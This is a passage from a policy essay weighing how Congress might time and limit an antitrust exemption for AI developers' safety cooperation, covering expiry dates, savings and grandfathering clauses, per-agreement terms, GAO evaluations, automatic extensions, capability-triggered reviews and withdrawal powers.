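Five and a half years would be long enough for the program in the example if it started promptly. A date in June also avoids September 30, when federal funding runs out, but supporters could not then count on a spending bill to include the renewal.

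However, a single term suits different kinds of agreement badly. Agreements to delay models need a long term but can harm customers the most, while agreements to share warnings could work with a short term and rarely harm customers. Congress could set separate dates, perhaps ten years for exchanging information and three for delays, but companies would argue about which date applies. For example, a developer that tells its rivals about a failed test is sharing information, but it may also be signaling them to stop work.

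A savings clause can be short too:

> If this exemption covered an act when the act took place, the act did not violate antitrust law, no matter when anyone sues or when the losses occur. Companies may keep using information they received under the exemption.

The words about losses would settle a question that the college exemption left open, since a decision made before expiry can keep costing customers money afterward. Developers have reason to care about lawsuits, because the consumers' suit of September 2026 names Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The objection to the clause is that people often discover harm late, when the clause would already have taken away their remedy. But it covers only conduct that met the exemption's conditions, so the risk to the public is small unless those conditions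 are loose.

Grandfathering asks more of the public, so it needs a limit:

> If a written agreement is filed with the Justice Department at least one year before the exemption ends, it stays protected until the agreement ends or until three years after the exemption ends, whichever comes first. The extension does not cover new members or broader terms.

The three-year limit is longer than the one or two years that European regulators have allowed. The filing deadline discourages a rush to sign in the last weeks, though some companies would rush a year earlier instead. The rule on new members also has a drawback, since companies that joined the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement in the final year would lose their protection before the original members did.

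The serious problem with grandfathering arises when Congress lets the exemption expire because it has done harm. The worst agreements could continue for three more years unless Congress passed a new law to stop them. Grandfathering therefore gives up much of the benefit of an expiry date, which is that harmful protection ends even if Congress can't agree on anything.

### A separate term for each agreement

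Congress could instead make the exemption permanent and limit the agreements made under it, as it did with the five-year voluntary agreements of the Defense Production Act:

> Protection for each agreement lasts five years from the day the companies file it. The attorney general may renew the protection for up to five years, but must publish the reasons first. A similar agreement among the same companies counts as a renewal.

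Under this clause, a testing program that started in 2034 would get the same five years as one that started in 2028. A single expiry date would give the later program less time. The clause's last sentence stops companies from getting another five years by renaming an old agreement.

This method works only when there is an agreement to file, and much useful sharing is less formal. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that a developer may brief officials about a new threat through "informal, ongoing" exchanges, and a researcher who calls a rival about a jailbreak will not register the call. Warnings would need a general rule, while testing bodies and promises to delay could have their own terms.

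The administration would decide on renewals, as it does under the Defense Production Act. It might approve every renewal, or delay one to get something else from the companies. Publishing its reasons would make either abuse easier to see, but this would not help customers much unless they had the right to challenge a renewal in court.

### Evidence before the vote

An expiry date produces a review only if somebody gathers the facts in time. One clause could require this:

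> At least one year before the exemption ends, the Government Accountability Office must publish an evaluation of its benefits and costs. Companies that use the exemption must keep monthly records of what they shared, tested and delayed, and must show them to the evaluators.

The records should start before the exemption does, to give evaluators a baseline. They should also cover delays that the companies considered and rejected, because an exemption that nobody uses can fail for several reasons. Some of this material would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact biological capabilities that led developers to hold back a model. The office could put it in a secret annex, but outsiders could not then check the most important evidence.

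Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. These evaluators could tell the office what companies had done, including things the companies would rather not report. But if they had helped to run an agreement, they might be less reliable judges of whether it was worth having.

None of this obliges legislators to pay attention. Congress ordered a good study of the college exemption and then barely used it. Congress could forbid renewal without an evaluation, but a later Congress can override that rule in the same law that renews the exemption. An evaluation is still worth having because it would at least give opponents of an automatic renewal something to cite.

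A formal notice would cost less:

> Eighteen months before the exemption ends, the attorney general must publish the expiry date, a list of the agreements still in force, and a recommendation on renewal.

The companies and their lawyers will already know the date, and they can't learn from the notice what Congress will do. In 2026 companies covered by the cybersecurity law learned only about four weeks ahead that their protection would continue. The list of agreements would mainly help everyone else, since customers can't object to an agreement they have never heard of. It would also expose the companies to pressure from opponents of an agreement, and some companies might prefer not to sign one.

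### When Congress misses the date

An automatic extension would prevent an accidental lapse:

> If no new law has renewed or ended the exemption by its expiry date, the exemption continues for 180 days. This can happen only once.

In the testing program example, six extra months would raise the average gain from 12.5 to 16.25 with a savings clause. The companies could use the time to finish a test or move the work to an arrangement that needs no exemption. The limit of one extension matters because the airline alliance between Delta and Aeromexico kept its immunity for years while regulators left its application undecided.

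Legislators would know about the extension, however, and would soon treat the second date as the real deadline, which would make the exemption's term 180 days longer. Congress could make the extension harder to rely on by allowing it only during a government shutdown. Both lapses of the cybersecurity law began when government funding ran out, so even this narrow version would have prevented the second lapse and at least shortened the first. Congress could also grant the extension only if the companies have handed over their records on time. This would give them a strong reason to cooperate with the evaluators when Congress most needs the evidence.

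### Reviews that follow the technology

AI can change a great deal before any of these dates arrives. According to Felstead, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold during a two-year exemption and more than 32,000-fold during a five-year one. The trend may not last that long, and task length is only a rough guide to danger. But legislators in 2028 can't know what developers will need to warn each other about in 2033.

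A term of four months would keep up with the technology and be useless for almost everything else. The members of the Frontier Model Forum needed about three times as long just to prepare their agreement. Congress could keep a longer term and add an early review:

> If independent testers find that the best AI model can complete tasks sixteen times as long as the best model could when the exemption began, the attorney general must review every delay agreement within 90 days. Protection continues during the review.

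At the rate METR found, the first review would come after sixteen months. If the clause required a review at every doubling, officials would have to start three a year and would probably stop taking them seriously. The clause calls for a review rather than ending protection automatically, because more capable models might make a delay more necessary.

A review triggered by measured progress in AI has a flaw that would be hard to fix. The companies decide which models the testers can see, and they may keep their strongest models for internal use. A bigger problem is that an agreement that succeeded in slowing AI development would also delay its own review, so the agreements that restricted development most would be reviewed least often. A second trigger would help, such as a finding that the safeguard the companies were waiting for now works. Someone would have to pay for that test and decide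 what counts as working, and the companies would have a stake in both.

### Narrow scope and the power to withdraw protection

No fixed term can follow technology this closely, so Congress might gain more by defining the exemption narrowly. If an exemption covers only delays needed to fix a specific danger, the protection ends without a vote once the companies have fixed it, whether that takes two months or four years. Felstead would protect pauses only when they have a narrow trigger, such as a newly discovered weakness or a dangerous new ability.

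Narrow definitions become outdated, though, when they list particular technologies. The cybersecurity law's 2015 wording contains nothing specific to AI, and a list of AI dangers written in 2027 could look just as dated by 2030. Describing the harm works better than naming the method. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement refers to abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and gives biological weapons and hacking only as examples. That wording will still make sense when the models change, but it also gives companies more room to claim that an ordinary commercial delay was about safety.

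An agency with power to withdraw protection could act sooner. Felstead describes a 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute that would have let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption otherwise protected. The 2026 bill leaves that power with the attorney general. Officials could end one harmful agreement without disturbing the rest, and the companies would not owe damages for relying on the exemption in good faith.

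The power to withdraw protection also creates uncertainty. Suppose the program in the invented example has no expiry date, but the companies see a 10 percent chance each year, after the first, that officials will end it. Its expected gain is about 21, compared with 12.5 under the two-year term with a savings clause. The two are equal when the yearly chance is about 18 percent, and above that the companies would prefer the expiry date. So a power to withdraw protection unsettles companies less than a short term only if they trust officials to use it rarely and for good reasons. The law could help by requiring evidence of harm and a few months' notice, but some bad agreements would then stay in place while officials prepared their case.

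If no one acts, a power of withdrawal lets a harmful agreement continue, while an expiry date ends a useful one. For warnings, wrongly letting an agreement continue does little damage, so narrow scope and a power of withdrawal would probably be enough. For promises to delay, either mistake could be serious, which is a reason to use both tools and give each agreement its own term.

Delay agreements could also set more of their own limits. Felstead notes that Anthropic has said a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." Congress could make those terms a condition of the exemption. Before stopping work, a developer would then have to name the test result that would let it start again and the outsider who would judge the test. An outer time limit would still be necessary because the parties might choose a result that no model could ever achieve.
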